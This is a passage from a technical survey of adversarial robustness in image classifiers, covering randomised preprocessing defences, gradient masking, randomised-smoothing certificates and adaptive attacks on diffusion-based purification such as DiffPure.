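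The fragile-perturbation account predicts this transfer between defences, because it treats all six as sources of error of roughly the same size. The account fits less well with the near-zero results on the diagonal for the three defences without randomness. With those defences, the attacker could exploit the exact operation, as Shin and Song did with one JPEG setting. The comparison also doesn't hold the size of the perturbation constant, so the Laplace images may work better partly because they are further from the originals.

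In a separate experiment, Dziedzic and Krishnan used a stronger form of frequency compression that discards half of the frequencies. Accuracy was as high as 50% against attacks with an L2 size of 0.4 that did not account for the compression, but it fell to 0% when the attacks used gradients computed through the compression.

### How much randomness hinders the attacker

Researchers had generally assumed that random defences defeat ordinary PGD and that an attacker needs EOT to break them. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by rerunning five published attacks without EOT. Each step still passed the image through the defence, but with only one random draw. They also adjusted the number of steps and, in some cases, the step size.

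| Defence | Published attack: steps × draws per step | Success | Attack without EOT: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of activations | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only each layer's largest activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues' log-odds detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

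The fourth defence is deterministic. Its output jumps when an activation enters or leaves the group of largest activations. The published attack smoothed out these jumps by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Ordinary PGD works against randomised defences because it already averages gradients across its steps. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes between them, and the random parts of successive gradients largely cancel. Gao and colleagues showed this with a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradient computations in total, the attack succeeded on 100% of images whether it took ten steps with five random draws each or 50 steps with one draw each. Most of these defences therefore did little to hinder an attack that included them in its gradient computations.

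EOT becomes useful when the noise is very strong. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images, using a classifier trained on such noise. Targeted attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten noise draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had already concluded from its case studies that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps a defence.

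### A one-dimensional example

Gao and colleagues also argue that a random defence loses its robustness as the classifier's output becomes less sensitive to the randomness. They illustrate this with examples that are each a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier uses the sign of x to predict the class and is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. An attacker who can move x by up to 1 reduces this to Φ(0), or 50%.

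The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of √2 and is centred on 2 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. The example has three further stages:

1. The classifier still goes by the sign of the sum. It is right for Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of positive examples and Φ(0) = 50% of negative ones, an average of 71.1%.
2. Retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1, halfway between the two new centres. Accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2), or 76.0%.
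3. The defender takes a majority vote over many draws. The noise cancels, and the label depends only on the sign of x, as it did without the defence.

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially correct examples that stay correct under attack. The table's last three columns instead give the share of all examples that are correct under attack, calculated from the same model for three attack sizes.

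| Stage | Clean accuracy | Initially correct examples that survive an attack of size 1 | All examples, attack of 0.5 | All examples, attack of 1 | All examples, attack of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 60.9% | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| Noise, retraining and voting | 84.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% |

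Their measure of robustness excludes examples that are misclassified before the attack. By this measure, noise raises robustness from 59.4% to 70.4%, retraining reverses part of the gain, and voting removes the rest. But at an attack size of 1, half of all examples are classified correctly at every stage, so the measured gain comes entirely from the excluded errors. Noise makes the classifier worse against the smaller attack and better against the larger one, because it moves every prediction closer to a coin toss.

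Their theorem extends the example to every position of the boundary between stages 1 and 2. Invariance here means the probability that the defended classifier gives the same label as the undefended one. The theorem holds that robustness, by their measure, strictly falls as invariance rises. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* lists four assumptions:

- The defence only adds a random number to x, and the classifier compares the sum with a threshold.
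- Training changes invariance only by moving that threshold.
- The defender introduces voting only after this training, and uses a large number of votes.
- The random number has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the attack size is 1.

With an attack size of 1, exactly half of all examples remain correct under attack wherever the threshold is. Robustness before voting is therefore 50% divided by clean accuracy, so it falls as clean accuracy improves. The theorem also can't explain why noise so often corrects attacked photographs. Recovery in images seems to come mainly from noise moving examples sideways around a curved boundary, whereas on a line noise can only move an example towards the boundary or away from it.

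Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Imagenette. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations and fine-tuned the classifier on the transformed pictures. Clean accuracy rose above 90%, and attack success rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but became much more effective afterwards. They probably failed at first partly because a classifier that can't recognise noisy pictures is also hard to steer towards a chosen class.

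Dziedzic and Krishnan seem to conclude the opposite, that noise gives almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the classifier trains with it. Their best results came from RobustNet, which adds noise to the input and before every convolutional layer. Training with noise can move the decision boundary away from clean images, a real benefit that the one-dimensional example excludes. However, EOT with ten draws cut RobustNet's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, so some of its robustness still came from making adversarial examples harder to find.

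### Why the unaware attacks failed

An adaptive attack that reduces accuracy to zero proves that adversarial images can still fool the defended model, but not that earlier attacks failed because the defence hid its gradients. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence never uses its gradient, so hiding it makes no difference to that attack.

Frequency compression, for example, is a linear operation with an exact gradient, so an attacker can differentiate through it without approximation. It still kept up to 50% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about it, so it must have removed their perturbations or disrupted them with its own error. An attacker who knew about it then found different perturbations that it neither removed nor disrupted. Both results are compatible with a fragile attack, and neither involves gradient masking.

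A fair test of masking compares two attacks that both include the defence but search differently. By this test, thermometer encoding is a case of masking. Its designers' attack took the encoding into account and left 50% accuracy, while BPDA reduced it to 0%. For random resizing, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, also because of a difference in search, since both attacks included the resizing. For Guo and colleagues' transformations, accuracy fell from over 60% to 0%, but the earlier attacks ignored the defence, so this fall combines the effect of including the defence with that of changing the search.

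Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms of masking. Single-step attacks may beat iterated ones, and attacks without gradient access may beat attacks that have it. Random sampling may find adversarial images that a gradient search misses. Raising the perturbation limit may not increase the success rate, and removing the limit may not bring the rate to 100%. With adversarially trained thermometer encoding, an attack without gradient access beat one that had it. Adversarial images made for another network reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%, while its designers' full-access attack left it at 80%.

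*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a defence with neither rounding nor randomness, which averaged a classifier's predictions over eight fixed crops of each CIFAR-10 image. Against PGD with full access, averaging gave 13.0% accuracy, compared with 4.1% for a single view, and another iterated attack reduced both to 0%. With adversarial training, averaging raised accuracy under PGD from 49.7% to 54.4%. Averaging over several crops gives at most a small benefit when the attacker can optimise over all of them.

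The adaptive results limit how much protection contraction could provide in these defences. JPEG at quality 25 kept 12.9% accuracy under Shin and Song's aware attack, compared with 1.6% for the undefended classifier under an attack of the same size. If JPEG reliably shrank all perturbations, accuracy should have been higher. The difference from the undefended classifier might be a small real effect, or the attack's ten steps might have been too few.

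### Attackers with less information

Recovering the correct labels is a real benefit when the attacker doesn't expect a defence. *MissClick* (2026) attacked two models that find the right place to click on a screenshot. JPEG compression or blurring cut the success of untargeted attacks from 75.07% to below 21% on one model, and from 72.93% to below 17% on the other. JPEG also lowered the first model's clean accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25%. The paper cautions that these results don't establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessing. Such tests remain common. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026), for example, evaluated six preprocessing defences with a single-step attack that didn't account for them.

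Mild processing does little even against attacks made for another model. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that JPEG at quality 90 and 6-bit rounding had limited effect on attacks against systems that locate objects or outline regions. Rounding to 6 bits adds a typical error of about 1.2/255 per value, which may be too small to reach the recovery window. The result also depends on the attack. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), one black-box attack succeeded 65.40% of the time against JPEG, and another 32.70%.

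Some black-box attackers search for adversarial examples by submitting images and seeing the results. Noise disrupts this search because the same image can receive different labels on successive queries. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the boundary. Against RobustNet, only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main search began. Even after they fixed the starting images and allowed 25,000 iterations, the attack failed to evade the defence. Repeating each query would help, but the attack already needs many queries and would then need several times more.

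Gao and colleagues accept that random defences hinder attackers who can make only a few queries. In a summary of their work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), they report finding no evidence that these defences protect against attackers with full access to the model, except when noise is used to certify predictions. A patient attacker may also work out which transformations the defender uses and average over them on a private copy of the model.

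An attacker can avoid most of the noisy queries by training a substitute network. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker training images labelled by the defended system. The attacker trained a new network on those labels, attacked it with ordinary gradients, and submitted the resulting images to the defended system. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that rely on queries alone because even a little noise can disrupt them.

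Seven of the nine tested defences improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over no defence. Feature Distillation, the modified JPEG of Liu and colleagues, gained 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had all the training data, but gained nothing or did worse than no defence when the attacker had less. ComDefend, which adds noise inside an autoencoder, performed about as well as no defence on CIFAR-10 and gained an average of 8.84 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. BaRT gained at least 12 points on CIFAR-10 against the attacker with all the data, but with ten groups of transformations its accuracy on clean images was about 48%, more than 40 points below the undefended network.

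Preprocessing also gives limited protection in newer systems. *VisualJevBench* (2026) tested black-box attacks on models that answer questions about images with outputs such as probabilities, scores or boxes. The attacker used changes in these outputs to guide the attack. JPEG compression, median filtering, resizing and colour rounding stopped 18–28% of the attacks that had succeeded without them. Median filtering stopped the most, but it also made 13.89% of the initially correct box decisions wrong.

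## What can be proved about added noise

Attacks can only put an upper limit on robustness, but one use of noise, called randomised smoothing, also gives a proven lower limit. The classifier votes over many noisy copies of an image, and no perturbation below a certain length can change the winner, even if the attacker knows every weight in the network.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

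*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a second classifier g from any base classifier f. Given an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise of scale σ is added to x.

Let p be the share of noisy copies that f puts in the most common class. If p is more than one-half, g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

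R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but they had to assume a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, the expression is a proven lower bound on that distance, whatever the boundary's shape. If the defender also knows that no other class has a share above q, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is never smaller.

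Suppose σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies get the same label. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee then covers a change of 82/255 to one colour value, or of about 1.5/255 to all 3,072 values. A full 8/255 perturbation has a length of 1.74, far outside the radius. For the guarantee to cover it at the same noise scale, f would have to mislabel fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion. The noise has a length of about 13.9, or 43 times the radius.

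### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The noisy copies of the clean image x form a round cloud centred on x. Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the cloud by δ without changing its shape. The defender knows only that the classifier assigns a share p of the original cloud to the correct class, and needs to work out how small that share could be after the shift.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's at any point z is exp(δ·z/σ² + b), where b doesn't depend on z. The ratio rises in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it. By a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, the worst possible classifier would assign the correct class only to the points where this ratio is lowest. Those points fill one side of a plane at right angles to δ, and the classifier would assign everything on the other side to another class.

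For the correct class to hold a share p of the first cloud, the plane must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the cloud towards the plane by the length of δ leaves the class with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is more than one-half when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other classifier does at least as well. In the example above, the correct class still gets at least 81% of the vote after a perturbation of length 0.1 and at least 68% after one of length 0.2.

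A classifier can match the worst case assumed in the proof, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone. Earlier proofs by other groups gave smaller radii.

Cohen and colleagues also show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its labels. The formula then gives the exact distance to the boundary, which is the same with or without noise. Smoothing can increase robustness only if the boundary is irregular. For example, a vote can correct the label of an adversarial image that lies in a narrow pocket of the wrong class.

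### Estimating the vote

A defender can't compute p exactly for a neural network, so they have to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. They put that bound into the formula, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Labelling an image without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

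The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the defender can conclude only that p is above about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1. More noise raises this limit but makes the object harder to recognise.

If the vote is too close, the defence abstains. An attacker who stays within the radius can't make another class win, but can sometimes bring the vote close enough to cause an abstention.

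*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a small chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. It builds networks whose Lipschitz constant is limited by design, which gives guarantees without sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) keeps the smoothing but replaces most of the sampling with a direct calculation, and reports that this reduces the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold.

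### Where accuracy in noise comes from

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the certificate depends on the classifier only through its vote probability, p, so the method works with any classifier. The proof requires no assumptions about photographs, and what a network has learned about images affects the certificate only through p.

A standard network has learned too little about noisy images for smoothing to be useful. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an unmodified CIFAR-10 classifier and got an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.25, the share of images it labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25, was 7%. Cohen and colleagues explain that noisy images barely overlap with natural ones in image space, so a network trained only on clean images has had no examples like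 them. They therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images, a method that raised certified accuracy from 7% to 59% in Salman and colleagues' comparison.

Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. For each vote, the defence adds noise, removes it, and classifies the result. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as f. This gave a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.25.

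The denoiser in this system only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The guarantee would hold even if the attacker's perturbation came through intact. Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean image and others to preserve the label that the classifier gives it. On CIFAR-10, the denoisers trained to preserve the label gave higher certified accuracy than those trained to reproduce the image.

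### Diffusion models as denoisers

A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many strengths. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used existing diffusion models as denoisers without retraining them. They found the step in the model's schedule where the noise matched σ, rescaled the noisy image to match that step, and ran the model once to estimate the clean image.

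Training a denoiser on many noise levels helped even when the test used only one. On CIFAR-10 with noise of scale 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate when the denoiser before it was trained only at that scale, and 72.3% accurate when the denoiser was trained on the full range.

Denoising errors still reduce the certified radius. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the model's error in estimating the noise. They searched for noise that made the classifier fail after denoising, and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

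The table gives certified accuracy for these approaches. The first row is a standard classifier with noise and voting but no denoiser.

| How the system copes with noise | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3% | 0% | 4% | 0% | – |
| Classifier trained on noisy images (2019) | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% | 12% |
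| Purpose-built denoiser (2020) | 41% | 19% | 33% | 14% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard cases (2025) | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 29% |

The classifiers differ between rows, so not all of the improvement comes from the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues used classifiers trained on larger datasets. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, their result at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, or 63.8% after further training on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so sampling error could shift their 74% by several points. The same classifier scored 62% on those images before it was trained on denoised images.

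A separate denoiser isn't essential either. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on attacks against its smoothed version, reached 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 with extra training data. At radius 3 on ImageNet, the best earlier method without a denoiser scored 23.4%, compared with 13.1% for the 2022 diffusion system. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original image and sometimes turns the object into one from another class.

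Running the full diffusion process, which adds a little fresh noise after each step, gave sharper and more lifelike images than a single pass. But the classifier was less accurate on them, because some of the new detail didn't match the original, while the single-pass images were blurry but mostly faithful. A multi-step process without fresh noise gave higher accuracy than either. On CIFAR-10 with noise of scale 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% after a single pass to 53.8%.

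Several groups have since changed how the parts fit together:

- *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model. It also proves that the recovered image is likely to lie within a bounded distance of the original.
- *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) drops the separate classifier and uses the diffusion model's own likelihood estimates to choose the label.
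- Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to do both jobs. They report ImageNet certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than with diffusion denoisers, at about one-85th of the computing cost.
- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a noise scale for each image. An attacker could exploit this by changing the chosen scale, so they certify the choice with a second smoothed classifier and keep the smaller of the two radii. At radii from 0.5 to 1 on CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy is 16–20% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods that adapt the noise.

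Even so, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) concludes that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Noise followed by rounding

The randomised discretisation that Dong and Mao extended to patches comes from Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*. Its guarantee limits how far an attacker can shift the probability distribution of the rounded image. The theorem given earlier measures this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, and its proof has three steps:

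1. With Gaussian noise alone, the divergence between the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).
2. Rounding both images by the same rule can't increase the divergence, because processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.
3. The correct class's lead in the vote falls by at most √(2 × KL).

With noise alone, the correct class therefore wins if ‖δ‖ is less than σ times its lead in the vote on the clean image. If σ is 0.25 and the vote splits 90% to 10%, the guaranteed radius is 0.2, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.32.

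Rounding the noisy pixels can lower this bound. If a pixel and its attacked version both lie close to the same cluster centre, they nearly always round to the same colour and contribute almost nothing to the divergence. The bound needs an extra term because an attack can also shift the centres. Zhang and Liang found that, even with this term, the bound on ImageNet was about one-third of that for noise alone.

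The order of the two operations matters, because rounding first can enlarge the changes that the noise then has to hide.

The guarantee is still very small for large pictures, because the bound adds up the worst case for every pixel. It covered ImageNet images only when the attacker could change each value by less than 0.1/255. The defence did much better in tests, with 46.0% accuracy when PGD could change values by 2/255, compared with 29.9% for noise alone and 8.7% for rounding to 2 bits. The attack averaged over 100 noise draws at each step but took only ten steps, so a longer attack might lower these scores.

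On MNIST, shrinking the image before the defence raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD. A certificate can improve without the system becoming more robust, because the proof sums over pixels and a smaller image has fewer of them.

Rounding can also give a guarantee without any sampling error. If the defender shifts the whole grid of rounding levels by a random amount, two values that differ by e round to different levels with probability e/D, where D is the bin width. The chance that at least one value in the image rounds differently is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is the attack's L1 size (the sum of the absolute changes) divided by D. If a class gets a share p of the votes over all shifts, it still wins after any attack with an L1 size below D(p − ½).

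This argument works even if every pixel uses the same shift. Stored pixel values have only 256 levels, so only a limited number of shifts give different results, and the defender can try them all. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) does this to get an exact guarantee. The guarantee mainly protects against changes to a few pixels. With D = 1 and p = 0.9, it covers perturbations up to an L1 size of 0.4, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L1 size of 96.

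### Noise added once to a standard classifier

The curved boundary described earlier, not the theorem's guarantee, explains why weak noise restored so many labels in the recovery tests. Noise of length 1.07 on a CIFAR-10 image has a scale of only 0.019, so even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies would certify a radius of 0.07. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations in Xu and colleagues' test were about four times that length.

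Adding noise once also makes the label random. The formula still gives a minimum probability of a correct label, such as the 81% in the earlier example, and voting over many noisy copies then makes the correct label nearly certain. But a standard classifier usually gets the label wrong at the noise scales needed for a useful radius, so voting doesn't help.

A certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. If an attacker moves an image beyond the radius to a point where the wrong class wins most of the vote, the same formula certifies the wrong label. The confidence level also assumes that the noise draws are independent of the image. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could look for an image that makes the vote on those draws fail.

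### High dimensions and L-infinity attacks

An attacker who can change each of d values by ε can produce an L2 change of ε√d. An L2 radius of R therefore protects against L-infinity attacks only up to R/√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of about a third of a pixel level to each value. Even a radius of 3, which the best system in the table certified for 29% of images, covers only two levels (2/255).

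Changing the type of noise can't remove this limit. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise distribution that guarantees L-infinity robustness for every base classifier. They proved that for 99% of pixel values, the mean squared noise must be at least on the order of

d ε² (1 − m)/m²,

where m is the winning class's lead over the runner-up. The typical noise per value must therefore grow with √d. For an 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10, ε√d is 1.74, which is more than the full range from black to white, although the proof leaves the constant factor open. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly finds that when the noise is independent for each pixel, no distribution depends on d in a substantially better way than Gaussian noise does.

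These limits apply to proofs that use only the vote and must hold for every base classifier. A proof that also used facts about a particular network could give a larger radius.

Blum and colleagues conclude that as images get larger, the required noise will eventually hide the useful information in them. That may be too pessimistic for photographs, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of a picture remain recognisable under stronger noise. If the width and height double, a network can average each group of four pixels and halve the noise, so σ and the L2 radius can both double. But √d also doubles, so the L-infinity guarantee stays the same.

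## Experiments that fix the randomness of diffusion purification

Unlike the certified systems in the previous section, diffusion purification normally runs once per image and gives no guarantee, so researchers measure its robustness with attacks. Early scores were high, and researchers have since tried to find out how much of this apparent robustness came from the purifier's effect on the image and how much from random numbers that the attacker couldn't predict.

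### The procedure and its original explanation

Nie and colleagues introduced the standard version, DiffPure, in 2022. It uses a diffusion model that can turn pure noise into a photograph over about 1,000 steps, but runs only the last 100 steps for CIFAR-10 or the last 150 for ImageNet. DiffPure first adds the amount of noise an image would have at that point in the process, and the model then removes it.

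The forward stage adds all the noise at once:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

Here x is the image the defender received, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The number ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. With the usual schedule it is about 0.90 at step 100, so the pixel values shrink by 5% and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or 0.16 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

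The reverse stage then repeats this step until t reaches 0:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)] + σₜ · zₜ.

The network's estimate of the noise is ε̂, and αₜ is ᾱₜ divided by ᾱₜ₋₁. Each step subtracts a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, zₜ, with scale σₜ. This sampler is called DDPM, after denoising diffusion probabilistic models. A variant called DDIM leaves out the fresh noise, so its reverse stage is deterministic. For one CIFAR-10 image, a DDPM purifier draws about 300,000 random numbers and a DDIM purifier draws 3,072.

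According to the original explanation, the forward noise washes out the perturbation and the model then restores a clean image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, summarise the theory behind it: as noise increases, the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images move closer together. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a related result for the reverse stage. With a perfect model, the probability of an output x̂ is proportional to

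p(x̂) · exp(−ᾱ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ))),

where p(x̂) is the density of natural images at x̂. The purifier should therefore favour images that are both natural and close to its input.

On CIFAR-10 the forward noise has an L2 length of about 8.9, five times that of the largest 8/255 perturbation, but the perturbation shrinks by only 5%. Along the perturbation's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, so the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are centred about ten standard deviations apart. The theory is about whole collections of images, which can become more alike while each pair remains distinct. Any removal therefore has to happen in the reverse stage. If the purifier did remove the perturbation from each image, an attacker would gain little by knowing the noise in advance.

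### Better attacks on DiffPure

DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. To get an exact gradient, an attacker must work back through about 100 successive runs of a large network, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. The evaluation therefore used the adjoint method, which treats the reverse stage as a continuous equation and solves a second equation to get the gradient. Numerical errors in that solution can make the gradient wrong.

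Lee and Kim instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and computed the gradient directly through this shortened process. Kassis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, computed the full gradient by storing a few intermediate images and recalculating the rest.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
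| Original, 2022 | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shortened process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, 200 steps × 20 draws | Shortened process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with EOT | Full | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD with EOT, 20 steps × 10 draws | Full | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD with EOT, 200 steps × 20 draws | Full | 48.93% |
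| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps | Full | 48.05% |

The experiments use somewhat different diffusion models, classifiers and test images, but accuracy under the heavier attacks is between 45% and 49% in all of them. In Lee and Kim's comparison, replacing the adjoint gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. That part of the original score came from inaccurate gradients in the evaluation, not from randomness in the defence.

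Randomness did weaken AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues found that its version for random defences counted an image as adversarial after a single misclassification, which could be luck. When they changed it to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy, DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 62.11% to 56.25%. PGD also became stronger with more random draws per step. With 20 steps, accuracy was 69.04% with one draw per step and 55.96% with ten.

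Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. GDMP, which steers each reverse step to keep the result close to the input, had an accuracy of 75.59% under BPDA. Lee and Kim reduced this to 24.06% by using gradients from the shortened process.

### Revealing the draws one stage at a time

Liu and colleagues tested how much purifiers of this type depend on secret random numbers by revealing the numbers to the attacker one stage at a time. They built one purifier with DDPM and another with DDIM, and attacked the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. When some of the numbers remained secret, the attacker averaged over ten samples at each step.

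If the forward noise provides most of the protection, both purifiers should respond similarly when the attacker learns it. They didn't. DDIM's accuracy fell from 42.19% to almost nothing, because the forward noise is its only source of randomness. DDPM barely changed:

| What the attacker knows about DDPM's random draws | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.27% |
| The forward noise | 45.41% |
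| The reverse noise | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

DDPM's accuracy fell by about 2 points when the attacker learned only the forward noise, by 12 with only the reverse noise, and by 30 with both. The combined drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops because either source of noise, if kept secret, hides much of what the attacker needs. The reverse noise seems to hide more, but one can't divide the 30 points neatly between the two stages.

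In the last test, the attacker knew the noise, but the purifier still added it and ran its full reverse stage. The noise was five times as large as the perturbation, yet the purifier protected only about one image in six. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers are poor at removing perturbations and mainly keep attackers from finding the most effective direction.

They also plotted the loss for 128 images along two directions. It rose steeply in the direction that the attacker found with known random draws, and much more gently in the direction found by averaging. By contrast, the loss of an adversarially trained classifier tends to stay fairly flat in every direction.

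### The part that survives and the remainder

Yuezhang and Wei turned the same idea into a formula:

robust accuracy = accuracy with known draws + remainder due to randomness.

The experiments fixed the random draws by computing a seed from the image's position in the test set and the diffusion step. Each image therefore had its own noise, which stayed the same during the attack and the final test. The experiments used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 200 ImageNet images with a limit of 4/255.

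| Attack on a DDPM-type purifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Fresh draw at each step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Gradient averaged over 15 draws at each step | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Made for one known set of draws, tested on another | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| Draws known | 23.7% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the first attack gives a surviving part of 23.7 points and a remainder of 48.2. With averaging, the remainder falls to 35.6. The formula is true by definition, since the remainder is whatever is left after subtracting the known-draw score. The size of the remainder depends on both the attack and the defence. If a heavier attack had lowered accuracy to the 46% that others measured for DiffPure, the remainder would have been closer to 22 points.

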